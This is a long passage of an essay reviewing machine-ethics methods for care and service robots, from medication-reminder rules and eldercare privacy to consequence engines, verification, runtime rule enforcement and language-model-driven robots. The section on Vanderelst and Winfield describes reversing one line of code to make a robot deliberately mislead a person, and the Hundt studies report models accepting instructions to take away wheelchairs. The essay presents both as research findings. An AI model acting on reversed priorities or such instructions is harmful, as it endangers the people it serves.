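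Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, imagine how this would look on an ordinary day. A resident is busy talking when the robot reminds him to take a drug that would make him more comfortable. He says he will take it later, and the robot accepts this and continues its rounds. When the robot returns to remind him again, he ignores it, although he will soon be in a lot of pain without the drug. The robot explains the problem, gets no answer and finds a nurse.

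The first condition has no term for autonomy, so under this rule preventing harm overrides every refusal, however well considered. The harm scale also has only one step in each direction, so a missed dose scores −1 whether it leads to a headache or a stroke. An ethicist could correct this by entering a case in which the patient is allowed to risk a headache, because the learning program would then prompt for a finer scale.

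### How the program learned the rule

The program starts with a rule that treats all actions as equally good. An ethicist enters cases along with the right answers, and the program makes a wrong answer out of each one by swapping the two actions. It then raises the thresholds in the rule until they exclude every wrong answer, adding another condition whenever a right answer would drop out. *GENETH* describes how the medication rule grew:

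1. In the first case, the patient will come to harm without the drug, and the ethicist chooses to notify. The program infers a duty to minimise harm.
2. In the second case, the drug brings a small benefit, and the ethicist chooses not to notify. Notifying does better on benefit, so the program asks what speaks for silence. The ethicist adds respect for autonomy.
3. In the third case, the benefit is large, and the ethicist chooses to notify. The values are the same as in the second case but the answer is the opposite, so the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist resolves it by widening the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2.
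4. In the fourth case, the benefit is small, but the patient does not respond at all. The ethicist chooses to notify, which contradicts the second case, and adds a duty to maximise interaction. The extended rule notifies the overseer whenever that duty favours doing so by at least 1.

The ethicist makes all the moral judgments here, and the program finds the gaps and contradictions between them. This division of work is useful because a nurse or relative can read the rule and trace each condition to the case it came from.

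Anderson and Anderson (2014) tested the rules in *GenEth* by putting 28 questions to five ethicists, covering medication reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. But one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person, the figure is 85%. About 60% of the questions were also cases the program had learned from. The test shows that the rules match these ethicists' views, but not that patients would accept them. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later tried the approach in simulation and on another physical robot.

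### When the patient may be confused

The Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult, and the robot's rule has no term for competence. An earlier rule they wrote for health workers did have one. Under that rule, which Hooker and Kim (2018) quote in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, a worker should challenge a decision that "isn't fully autonomous" if accepting it would do any harm or seriously reduce the patient's welfare. A worker following it accepts a competent patient's refusal of a vital drug, whereas the robot reports the refusal.

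The difference is partly defensible. Telling a nurse is milder than pressuring the patient again, and the nurse can find out why the patient refused, which the robot probably can't.

A simple way to represent a patient who may be confused is to set autonomy to 0 for both actions, on the ground that overriding a confused refusal violates nothing. For the vital drug, the difference is then (2, 0, 0), and the robot still notifies the overseer. For the vitamin, it is (0, 2, 0), which meets the third condition, so notifying is preferable to silence. But swapping the two actions gives (0, −2, 0), which also meets the third condition, so silence is also preferable to notifying, and the robot may do either.

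| Refused tablet | Competent patient, robot's rule | Competent patient, health worker's rule | Confused patient, robot's rule | Confused patient, health worker's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital drug | Notify | Accept | Notify | Challenge |
| Vitamin | Accept | Accept | Tie | Accept |

The tie is a mistake, since on these values notifying brings a small benefit and has no drawback. It arises because nobody gave the program such a case, and *GENETH* warns that the rule's answers to new cases are only provisional. An ethicist could add the case in a few minutes.

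Finding out whether the patient is confused is harder. Competence can change during the day and from one decision to another. A woman with early dementia may be unable to manage her bank account but still know that a tablet makes her sick. If the robot treated refusal itself as a sign of confusion, it would override every refusal. A fixed rule can at least require the robot to refer doubtful cases to someone who can talk to her, but that person still has to judge her competence that day.

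### Agreeing in advance

Hooker and Kim reject the vitamin case's assumption that telling an overseer violates the patient's autonomy. On their account, one person violates another's autonomy by interfering with what she has decided to do. A patient may prefer that the overseer not know, but a preference is not a plan of action, and telling the overseer does not stop her from doing anything. Doing so would interfere only if it had consequences, for example if the institution withdrew privileges from patients who skipped their medicine.

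Even then, they argue, the robot may notify the overseer if the patient agreed beforehand. For the agreement to be real, staff should discuss it with her instead of handing her a stack of papers, and she must have a realistic alternative to agreeing. The second requirement is hard to meet. If the only nursing home with a free room uses the robot for everyone, her signature is little evidence that she really agreed.

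Consent suits the medication case because the patient can say which tablets matter to her. She might allow reports about her heart drug but not her vitamins, or ask for reports about everything because she knows she is forgetful. The robot then doesn't have to judge how much autonomy is worth.

Hooker and Kim raise another objection, which consent does not remove. The Andersons' numbers work when the person who refuses treatment is the only one who would benefit from it. If a resident refuses an antibiotic for an infection that could spread through the home, her decision also affects thirty other people, and it isn't clear why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many of them there are.

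Advance consent also gets weaker as a person changes. Suppose a woman agreed two years ago that the robot should report missed heart tablets. She now has dementia, and she cries whenever a nurse comes to ask about them. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the wishes people formed while competent should govern their later care. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that carers must also consider what the person enjoys and fears now. A robot that followed only the signed form would apply Dworkin's view without anyone noticing.

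### Being watched

Even a reminder robot monitors people, because it can't report a missed tablet without observing whether they take it. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, faults the Andersons for leaving out privacy, dignity and bodily integrity, and for relying on ethicists instead of the people who receive care. Hooker and Kim's narrow idea of autonomy leaves a similar gap, because a woman may hate having a camera in her bedroom even if it interferes with none of her plans.

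Misselhorn asks how often a robot should intervene when someone isn't moving. A man who fears lying on the floor all night will be glad if the robot checks on him every half-hour, while a woman who values her independence will be annoyed by the same checks. Misselhorn proposes a robot that asks each user to choose between options in a series of scenarios, works out how the user ranks values such as health and privacy, and keeps adjusting as the user comments on its decisions. This would suit individuals much better than one rule for everybody, but the robot would have to collect more information about each user to learn what they value.

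Designers can protect some privacy with fixed rules. Software can analyse images inside the robot and send only an alarm, so that nobody watches the woman it cares for live. A rule that kept cameras out of the bathroom would also be easy to enforce, but many falls happen there, and she could break a hip and not be found until morning. She bears both the risk to her privacy and the risk of an undiscovered fall, so she should choose between them. The robot also records her visitors and home helpers, who have not made that choice.

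Monitoring becomes more serious when the robot acts on what it detects. Few people would object to a robot that turns off a forgotten cooker, but Sharkey and Sharkey worry about a gradual slide from there to robots that stop people from doing anything risky. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014), argue that older adults should be as free to take risks as younger ones, so a care robot should generally put their autonomy before their safety. The Andersons' rule ranks the two in the opposite order.

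Monitoring can also give people more freedom. Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston found that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots, many of them monitoring devices, used physical restraints less. The homes chose whether to buy robots, so better management may explain part of the difference. Still, monitoring someone with a sensor under the mattress is clearly better than tying them to the bed.

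### Robots that seem affectionate

Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow make the strongest case against companion robots in *In the hands of machines?* (2006). They argue that a robot does not care about anyone, so a person who feels loved by one is mistaken. Most people want to be loved, not just to believe they are. On this view, happiness that depends on this mistake does not make a person's life better, and trying to produce such happiness is wrong.

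Defenders reply that many users know the robot is a machine. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has questioned whether emotional robots need to deceive anyone, since people respond to fictional characters without believing in them. A woman can stroke a robotic seal and talk to it without being deceived. Sharkey and Sharkey also accept that people can enjoy a robot pet in this way.

Trials show that robot pets can help, and they hint at how much of the help depends on the robot:

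| Trial | People | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marian Banks and colleagues (2008) | 38 residents of three US care homes | Robot dog, real dog or no visits | Both dogs reduced loneliness, with no clear difference between them |
| Hayley Robinson and colleagues (2013) | 40 residents of a New Zealand care home | Paro or ordinary activities, for 12 weeks | Loneliness fell in the Paro group compared with the others |
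| Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) | 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care homes | Paro, a plush toy or usual care, for 10 weeks | Paro engaged residents more than the toy did, but was not clearly better for mood or agitation |

The Australian trial is by far the largest and has the best comparison, because its plush toy looked like Paro with the electronics switched off. Residents with Paro showed more pleasure than those with usual care, but the three groups did not differ on a standard questionnaire about agitation. Much of the emotional benefit may therefore come from holding something soft, which requires no pretence of affection. The loneliness results come from two small trials, and 38 people are too few to show that a robot dog is as good as a real one.

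New York's Office for the Aging reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among ElliQ users in 2023, but without a comparison group. Unlike Paro, ElliQ holds conversations, so the Paro trials don't show whether a talking robot would help or mislead people more than the seal does. None of the three trials measured whether residents had more say over their lives.

A designer can prevent the most obvious lies by forbidding a talking robot to claim that it loves or misses anyone. This rule does little for a man with dementia who believes his robot seal is alive and asks whether it will be hungry while he is in hospital. Bluntly correcting him might distress him every time he asks. A nurse might answer that she will look after the seal, which could be kind or condescending depending on the man and how he is that day.

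### Less time with people

Sparrow and Sparrow also object to robots that involve no pretence. A floor-cleaning robot, for example, may replace a cleaner who was one of the few people an older man talked to all week. Aimee van Wynsberghe, who opposes building artificial moral agents, gives a fuller account of what he loses. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) summarises her position that care is a relationship and not a set of tasks, and that designers therefore have to consider how a robot affects the relationship as well as how well it performs the task.

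Under van Wynsberghe's care-centred design method, an exoskeleton worn by a nurse is better than a robot that lifts patients on its own, although a safety assessment might rate the two equally. When a nurse lifts a patient, they make eye contact, and the nurse may notice the patient wince. A robot that lifts on its own removes this contact. The exoskeleton protects the nurse's back just as well and keeps her with the patient.

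Defenders such as Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson (2010) answer that robots could relieve carers of drudgery and give them more time for company. Whether this happens depends on the task and on the employer. Take a home with 40 residents where robots save ten hours of staff time a day, or 15 minutes per resident. (The figures are illustrative.)

| What the robots take over | The home keeps its staff | The home cuts ten hours of staff time |
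|---|---|---|
| Deliveries, which involve no contact | 15 minutes more contact each | No change |
| Lifting, which involves contact | No change | 15 minutes less contact each |

The manager decides which column applies, so no constraint in the robot's planner can determine it. The Japanese findings are encouraging. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and kept them longer, and the workers shifted effort towards tasks that need a human touch. But Japan has a severe shortage of care workers, and a home that could easily replace staff might behave differently.

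Carers themselves are fairly positive. Londoño and colleagues showed videos of four robots to 298 people who work in health care, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. The participants rated each robot on scales from 1 to 7:

| Robot | Overall rating, US | Overall rating, Mexico and Chile | Intention to use, US | Intention to use, Mexico and Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers supplies | 5.84 | 6.21 | 4.85 | 3.67 |
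| Helps lift patients into bed | 5.46 | 6.10 | 4.35 | 3.74 |
| Measures vital signs | 5.73 | 6.09 | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Exoskeleton that helps patients walk | 6.07 | 6.59 | 4.34 | 3.55 |

Participants in Mexico and Chile liked the robots more than Americans did but were less likely to expect to use one within two years. Many of them raised concerns about the robots' cost and unequal access to them, which may explain why fewer expected to use one. Americans worried more about biased software and about who would be accountable for errors.

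On the ethical questions, people in both groups rated the walking exoskeleton above the lifting robot and the vital-signs monitor. That fits van Wynsberghe's view reasonably well, since the exoskeleton lets patients do more for themselves, while the other two replace some human contact. The differences between robots were small, though. In written answers, participants wanted people to keep overseeing the robots and worried that automated monitoring would leave patients with less comfort and emotional support. One feared that staff would stop noticing clinical signs that call for human judgment. Many were sceptical about robots in psychiatric and children's wards, where patients may not understand what the machine is.

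The study has clear limits as evidence about care for older people. The participants judged short videos and had not worked with the robots, and none of the four robots was a companion. The participants also answered as staff, and a nurse may welcome a robot that spares her back the strain of lifting even if the patient being lifted feels treated like an object.

### What can be settled beforehand

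Much of the harm in these examples is predictable, so people can deal with a good deal of it before the robot arrives:

| Harm | What a fixed rule can do | What the person can choose in advance | What someone must judge at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a refusal | Limit reports to certain medicines, after a set delay | Which medicines, and who hears about them | Whether she understands what she is refusing today |
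| Constant monitoring | Send alarms instead of pictures | Which rooms, and how often the robot checks | Whether an unusual silence is a nap or an emergency |
| Seeming affection | Forbid the robot to claim feelings | Whether to have a companion robot at all | What to tell a confused person who thinks it is alive |
| Less human contact | Require a minimum number of visits by people | Which tasks a person should always do | Whether someone is lonely this week |

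Preventing injury is therefore not enough, but most of what else is needed does not require a robot to reason about right and wrong. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) says elder care is too varied for designers to easily write a complete set of rules, but care usually allows more time than driving, where a car has a second to brake. When someone refuses a pill, there is often an hour for a nurse to come and talk to them.

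A robot cannot always avoid a moral decision by calling a person, because the patient may object to the call. Suppose a woman falls at night, gets up with the robot's help and asks it not to tell her daughter, who wants to move her into a nursing home. She seems unhurt, but she may have hit her head. Calling the daughter would override the woman's wishes, but if the robot tells no one, a bleed inside her skull could go untreated. It would help a great deal if, months earlier, she had chosen a night nurse for the robot to call, who would check on her and keep the fall confidential.

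## Do built-in moral constraints work?

A robot set up to call a night nurse after a fall protects the woman who fell only if it detects the fall and its software then makes the call. Researchers have tried several ways of building moral rules into robots, and in most of their tests the software applied its rules correctly to the facts it received. The tests are much weaker evidence that a robot could gather those facts itself.

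### Simulating what each action would do

Suppose a robot and a person are both moving towards a hole in the ground, and only the robot can detect it. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a "consequence engine" for this situation. It works in four steps:

1. It lists the actions the robot could take next.
2. It simulates each one, including how the person is likely to move.
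3. It scores the danger to the robot and to the person, where 0 is safe, 4 is a slow collision and 10 is a fall into the hole.
4. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person.

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0 | 10 |
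| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Go right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Going right is the only action that keeps the person out of the hole, so the robot deliberately gets in her way, although it would normally avoid a collision.

The trials used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. A second e-puck, which could not detect the hole, stood in for the human. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. The engine ran on a laptop and compared about 30 possible moves every half-second, predicting ten seconds ahead.

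On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. With one "human" heading for the hole, it also succeeded every time, by moving close enough to trigger the other robot's collision avoidance and turn it away. The researchers then added a second "human" at the same distance from the hole. In a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) gives the counts:

| "Humans" rescued | Runs |
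|---|---|
| Neither | 14 |
| One | 16 |
| Both | 3 |

The robot had time to rescue at least one "human" in every run, but videos showed that it sometimes started towards one, switched to the other and reached neither. The engine started afresh every half-second and gave neither priority. In the successful runs, small differences in position and timing happened to favour rescuing one of them.

Winfield had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two rescues, partly because he thinks ethicists should write such rules. But the 14 failures had little to do with ethics, since either rescue would have been acceptable. A rule to finish one rescue before starting another would probably have prevented most of them.

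The robot also had a lot of help. A camera system around the arena tracked every robot, and the researchers gave the engine the position of the hole. They had also programmed the engine's model of the arena beforehand, so the robot could not respond if its surroundings changed.

*An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) describes four further experiments in which a humanoid robot protected a second humanoid that stood in for a person. Simulation works well for predicting this kind of physical danger, but *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* points out that it is little use for predicting threats to someone's free will or to privacy within a family. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, quoted by Winfield on Robohub, concluded that his robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, which is a much weaker claim than saying it can choose the right action overall.

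### One line between helping and harming

A robot that can predict what will hurt someone can also use that prediction to hurt them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this with two humanoid robots 60 centimetres tall. One played a human who had to walk to one of two buttons on the floor without knowing which was correct. The other played an assistant that had the answer and could walk to either button, point to either button or do nothing.

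The assistant's software predicted where each action would lead the "human" and scored the result as

q_h = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the distance in metres between the "human" and the wrong button at the end. Standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and standing a metre away from it scores almost 1. The software also calculated the same score for the assistant itself, q_e. Changing one line of code determined which score the assistant maximised:

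| Version | Quantity maximised | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Pointed to the correct button if the "human" was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | q_e | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the "human" did |
| Aggressive | −q_h | Pointed to the wrong button if the "human" was heading for the correct one |

In the 2016 version of their paper, Vanderelst and Winfield thought ethical robots could be a pragmatic way to prevent some harm. In the published version (2018), they seriously doubted that anyone should build ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. They warned that a manufacturer could exploit its customers, a user could choose bad settings or, worst of all, a hacker could turn a whole fleet of cars into weapons.

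Leaving out the moral rules would reduce this danger less than they suggest, because any driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will go in order to avoid them, and an attacker could use those predictions to hit pedestrians. Nallur warns that even a typing error could accidentally reverse the priorities of a robot with moral rules, but a careful check before release can catch that kind of mistake.

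### What a mathematical proof covers

Formal verification is the most thorough check because it proves mathematically that a statement about a program is true in every situation, whereas testing covers only a sample. One method, model checking, uses software to work through every state the program can reach.

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to software that chooses between plans. People first give the software an ethical policy, a list of principles ranked by importance. A separate planner then proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate. The software prefers plans with the fewest and least serious violations.

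The main example is an uncrewed aircraft in an emergency. In *Specifying Agent Ethics* (2024), landing in a field with overhead power lines violates the highest of four ranked principles, because it could damage critical infrastructure and objects on the ground. The researchers proved that the software chooses a plan that violates a principle only when every other available plan is worse. A proof like this would fail if the sign of the score were flipped, as in Vanderelst and Winfield's aggressive robot.

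The proof shows only that the software picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". A belief here is a statement that the program stores and treats as true, such as "there is a patient in the corridor". Suppose the hospital's delivery robot used this method and its sensors missed a man sitting on the floor. The planner would not label the route past him as dangerous, and the robot could take it without contradicting the proof.

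Researchers limit their proofs to the part of the system that makes decisions, because a model checker needs a manageable number of states and the physical world has far too many. They rely on separate engineering analysis for what those decisions cause. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) states that its guarantees are about the system's decisions, "not about its external effects".

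In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the consequence engine experiment with two "humans" on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. At each step, each "human" had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The researchers proved that the robot always reached its destination, but they could not prove that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the second "human".

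They then proved a narrower statement for each of the two "humans": if the robot believes that the "human" is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen in. A robot with a broken camera would satisfy both statements, since it would never believe that anyone was in danger.

The grid also revealed an unintended unfairness. The robot's first move always took it to the same corner, purely because of how the software chose between equally good squares. From there it could always reach the first "human" but not always the second, so the first was never lost. Model checking is useful for finding such flaws before they affect real people.

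Nallur objects that this kind of verification assumes a single context that the designers foresaw, and only one possible plan. The objection about context is fair, but the one about plans is not, because the aircraft's software compares several plans.

### Rules with exceptions

A care robot needs many small rules, and most of them have exceptions. SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they cover, put both into a standard form. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine of them for a humanoid that helps diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre with exercise and meals. One applies during training:

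- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless she did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage her,
- unless the robot has already encouraged her, in which case ask her on the screen how to continue,
- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case tell her that the session is suspended and alert a nurse.

In the formal version, each exception counts only if all the earlier ones also apply. This produces some odd results:

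| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next exercise after a minute |
| Yes | No | No | Encourage her |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask how to continue |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Encourage her |
| No | No | Yes | Next exercise after a minute |

De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not stop a session whenever a patient lost motivation, and they expect the robot's ordinary software to handle severe problems. But if a patient finished her repetitions and then felt chest pain, the robot would give her another exercise unless the ordinary software prevented it. A nurse who read the rule in plain English would probably not expect this.

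A separate layer of software enforces the rules while the robot works:

1. A monitor turns sensor data into conditions, such as "the user is not exercising".
2. An enforcer applies the rules to these conditions and works out what the robot must do.
3. An executor translates this obligation into tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the layer on 750 randomly chosen combinations of conditions, and it produced the right obligation every time. The average delay was 76 milliseconds. That makes no difference to a patient resting between exercises, but a car at 20 metres per second would travel about 1.5 metres in that time. Evaluating 60 rules with about 300 clauses in all took less than 300 milliseconds.

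The perfect score shows that the software follows the rules, but not that the rules are good, because the researchers derived the right answers from the same rules. They also simulated the robot's perception. They tried only the exercise rule on a real humanoid, ARI, and the prototype could not yet handle time limits such as the one-minute rest. Four academics who had published on SLEEC methods reviewed the rules and improved several, but no patients or nurses reviewed them.

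De Sanctis and colleagues count a robot's situation as ethically acceptable when none of its rules calls for a correction, assuming that the rules are complete. If a rule is missing, conduct it would have corrected counts as acceptable. They acknowledge that a robot can behave unacceptably if it has no rules, if its rules leave something out, or if it fails to carry out an obligation. A fourth possible cause, which they don't list, is a monitor that reports the wrong conditions.

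The separate layer lets people change the rules without rewriting the robot's other software, even while the robot is running. For example, a home could add a rule for one resident's religious diet. Vanderelst and Winfield would see a risk in this, because anyone who can add a rule can probably also delete one.

### Learning which reasons count

A robot trained by trial and error can learn to do a task well, but it is hard to tell afterwards why it acted as it did. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) keeps the training but adds explicit reasons that restrict what the robot may do. The test case is a simulated robot that delivers a package across a narrow bridge. People walk on the bridge, and some fall into the water and will drown unless the robot rescues them.

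The robot's theory of reasons consists of rules that link a fact to an obligation. If someone is in the water, the robot must rescue them. If someone is on the bridge, it must not push them off. The theory can also rank the rules in case the robot cannot follow both. The method works roughly as follows:

1. The robot receives the morally relevant facts.
2. A reasoning unit derives the obligations, using the ranking if they conflict.
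3. A "shield" can block every move that would break a prohibition, so the robot cannot choose it however much time it would save.
4. If there is a duty to act, a network trained for that duty takes over. Otherwise, the robot continues with its delivery.
5. When the robot gets something wrong, a "moral judge" names the reason it missed, and the reasoning unit adds a rule or changes the ranking.

The shield is a moral constraint, but the duty to rescue is a task that temporarily replaces the delivery. This design improves on a driving program that has learned only from penalties, because an investigator can look up which reason the robot acted on.

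In early tests, the robot learned its reasons from feedback and acted on them. The tests were all in simulated bridge worlds, and the judge was a simple program that always gave the feedback its programmer intended. Human judges, however, will disagree with one another and sometimes contradict themselves.

Dargasz suggests that a robot that had learned to rank rescue higher would arguably be reasoning soundly if it pushed one person off a bridge to rescue another from drowning. A side constraint in Nozick's sense would forbid the push. The person pushed would also need rescuing, and might drown first. The method ranks reasons without calculating how likely each outcome is, which Dargasz discusses as a weakness.

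### A governor that judges descriptions

Arkin's governor for weapons checked proposed attacks against rules that people had written. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, replace most of those rules with a small language model. They trained it on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. The governor gives the model a written description of a robot arm's next task, and the model returns the probability p that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

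R = 0.6·p + 0.2·(1 − the larger of p and 1 − p) + 0.2·(the variance of p and 1 − p)

If R reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of carrying out the task.

The second and third terms are meant to account for the model's uncertainty, but they add nothing to the decision. With only two possible answers, all three terms depend on p alone, and as p rises, the increase in the first term always outweighs any fall in the other two. R therefore always rises with p, so any threshold for R is equivalent to some threshold for p.

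The model classified about 73% of the test descriptions correctly:

| Actual label | Model's answer: acceptable | Model's answer: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unacceptable | 419 | 866 |

The filter missed about a third of the unacceptable actions and wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the acceptable ones. That miss rate is too high for the filter to count as conservative, although Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut call the results consistent with a conservative safety filter. During training, its errors on familiar examples almost disappeared while its errors on new ones grew, a sign that it was memorising the examples.

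The governor is meant to work alongside ordinary safety sensors because it evaluates only the text. For example, it cannot detect from "Hand the patient her glass" whether the glass holds water or bleach.

### Robots run by language and vision models

Some newer robots use a large language or vision model to interpret an instruction and decide how to carry it out. Google DeepMind has tried to guide such models with written rules called robot constitutions. Its ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model recognises undesirable actions, using real-world scenes and situations based on hospital injury reports. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* reports that, with an automatically generated constitution, a model agreed with human judgments in 84.3% of cases at best. This was higher than with a human-written constitution or none, but the model still disagreed with people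 in about one case in six.

A constitution placed in a model's instructions makes a bad action less likely. It is not a moral constraint in the strict sense, because nothing in the software rules the action out the way Dargasz's shield does.

In a 2022 experiment, Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested what can go wrong without such safeguards. They had a robot arm with a vision model sort blocks that had people's faces on them. When told to pick the "criminal", the robot chose Black men about 10% more often than white men. It should have picked nobody, because a face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal.

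In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Hundt and colleagues asked several language models about robot tasks. The models rated "mute" people, but not "able-bodied" people, as untrustworthy. They also accepted instructions to take away someone's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. The researchers examined the models' answers, not robots at work. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

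Neither result involves a collision, so a bumper or a safe following distance would not have helped. A separate enforcement layer could help by preventing the robot from moving a wheelchair without its user's consent, regardless of the language model's output. But the layer would have to recognise the wheelchair, identify its user and determine whether that person had agreed.

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a general filter of this kind, which works even if nobody can inspect the model that chose the action. It replaces the proposed action u₀ with the action u that minimises

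‖u − u₀‖² + η·Ψ

where Ψ adds up how badly u violates each norm and η sets how much violations matter.

Suppose the hospital's delivery robot plans to drive at 1.5 metres per second where the limit is 0.75, and Ψ is the excess speed. With η = 1, the filter slows the robot to 1.0, which still breaks the limit. With η = 1.5 or more, it slows the robot to exactly 0.75. So η, which somebody has to choose, determines whether the filter works as a weight or as a constraint.

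Batzorig and colleagues criticise ethical governors and consequence engines for judging single actions or short plans, when small deviations can add up over time. This is a good point about robots that share a home with someone for years. For example, forty reminders a day are harmful even if each one is harmless by itself. Their own filter would detect this only if someone had written a norm about the number of reminders, because Ψ is zero for every action that breaks no norm.

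### Are some moral choices impossible for a computer?

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, argue that no amount of engineering can make a machine choose rightly every time. They imagine an engineer with a criminal past who delivers new software for a railway switch. She may have hidden an instruction in it that will one day send a trolley into a group of workers. A robot with the complete code must release her if the software is safe and detain her if it is not.

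One of these choices is clearly right, and the robot has all the information. Yet no program can make the right choice for every piece of software she might deliver. The argument builds on Alan Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever:

1. Suppose a program A could always answer this question correctly.
2. Someone could then write a program B that uses A to ask whether a given program stops when it receives its own code as input. If the answer is yes, B runs forever. If the answer is no, B stops.
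3. Now give B its own code. If B stops, A must have answered that it doesn't. If B runs forever, A must have answered that it stops.
4. A is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Englert and colleagues show that no method can determine, for every program, whether a particular instruction will ever run, even if the engineer guarantees that her software always finishes quickly.

The mathematics is correct, but its implications for real robots are more limited than the title suggests. It rules out a method that works for every possible program, but Englert and colleagues acknowledge that a method can still work for some. A railway could also avoid having to detain the engineer by refusing any software that came without a proof of its safety, since checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one. This would exclude some safe software.

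Many robots also avoid the problem because their calculations are bounded. The consequence engine compares about 30 moves over ten seconds and then stops, and a SLEEC enforcer works through a fixed list of rules. Any real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state it can reach.

In practice, this only partly solves the problem. A controller with just 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verification is therefore feasible only for small or simply structured programs, and barely feasible for a large language model. Limiting how far ahead the robot looks also leaves it unable to prevent some harms, such as one that takes eleven seconds to occur when the engine simulates only ten.

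The argument also does not favour leaving such decisions to people. Englert and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether a human guard could do better with the engineer's code.

A simpler case from the same paper is a greater worry for robotics. A woman is pulling a lever to send a trolley towards some workers, and the only way to stop her is to shoot her. The person with the gun doesn't know that the switch has rusted and won't move, so the shot would injure her for nothing. No theorem is needed to explain this mistake, because it comes from not knowing the state of the switch.

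### People the robot does not detect

In nearly all of these tests, someone or something other than the robot supplied the facts:

| Method | Where the facts came from |
|---|---|
| Consequence engine | Tracking cameras and a map made beforehand |
| Verified choice of plans | Labels attached to each plan |
| SLEEC enforcement | Simulated perception |
| Reason-based learning | The simulated bridge world |
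| Neuro-symbolic governor | Written descriptions of tasks |

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* found the same pattern in older systems, including Arkin's governor and the medication robot. Their case studies either gathered evidence in very simple ways or gave the software facts that were already in a suitable form.

A moral constraint protects only the people a robot detects, and only from the harms its software represents. Suppose the delivery robot passes 500 people a day and its sensors miss one in a thousand. It will then miss someone every two days on average, and its rule against jostling patients will not protect that person, even if the robot never breaks it. Better sensors might help, though better moral reasoning would not. Sensors help less with other harms. A camera can detect a patient in a doorway without showing that she is frightened or that she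 never agreed to the robot's presence.

Some constraints work without detecting anyone. A hospital could limit a robot to 0.75 metres per second everywhere, not just where its sensors detect people, which would reduce the danger to any patient the sensors miss. The robot would then take 200 seconds instead of 100 to travel down an empty 150-metre corridor.

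## Whose moral standards should a robot follow?

If a hospital slows its delivery robot everywhere, a nurse waiting for a drug might find it too slow, while a patient who walks with a frame might want it to go even slower. Any speed limit the hospital sets, or its decision not to set one, favours somebody's view, and most of the people the robot passes never chose to have it there.

A cyclist has even less say over a driverless taxi. Suppose the taxi could overtake her now, legally but with little room, or wait for a wider stretch of road, and that waiting lowers her risk of death by one in 100 million (an illustrative figure). At the official 2015 US values for preventing a death and for travel time, that reduction is worth about 9 cents, or 25 seconds of one passenger's time. With three passengers, it justifies a wait of only about eight seconds. The cyclist might well object that her safety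 shouldn't depend on how full the taxi is. Somebody has to decide whether cars should use this calculation, and with what values.

### What players of the Moral Machine chose

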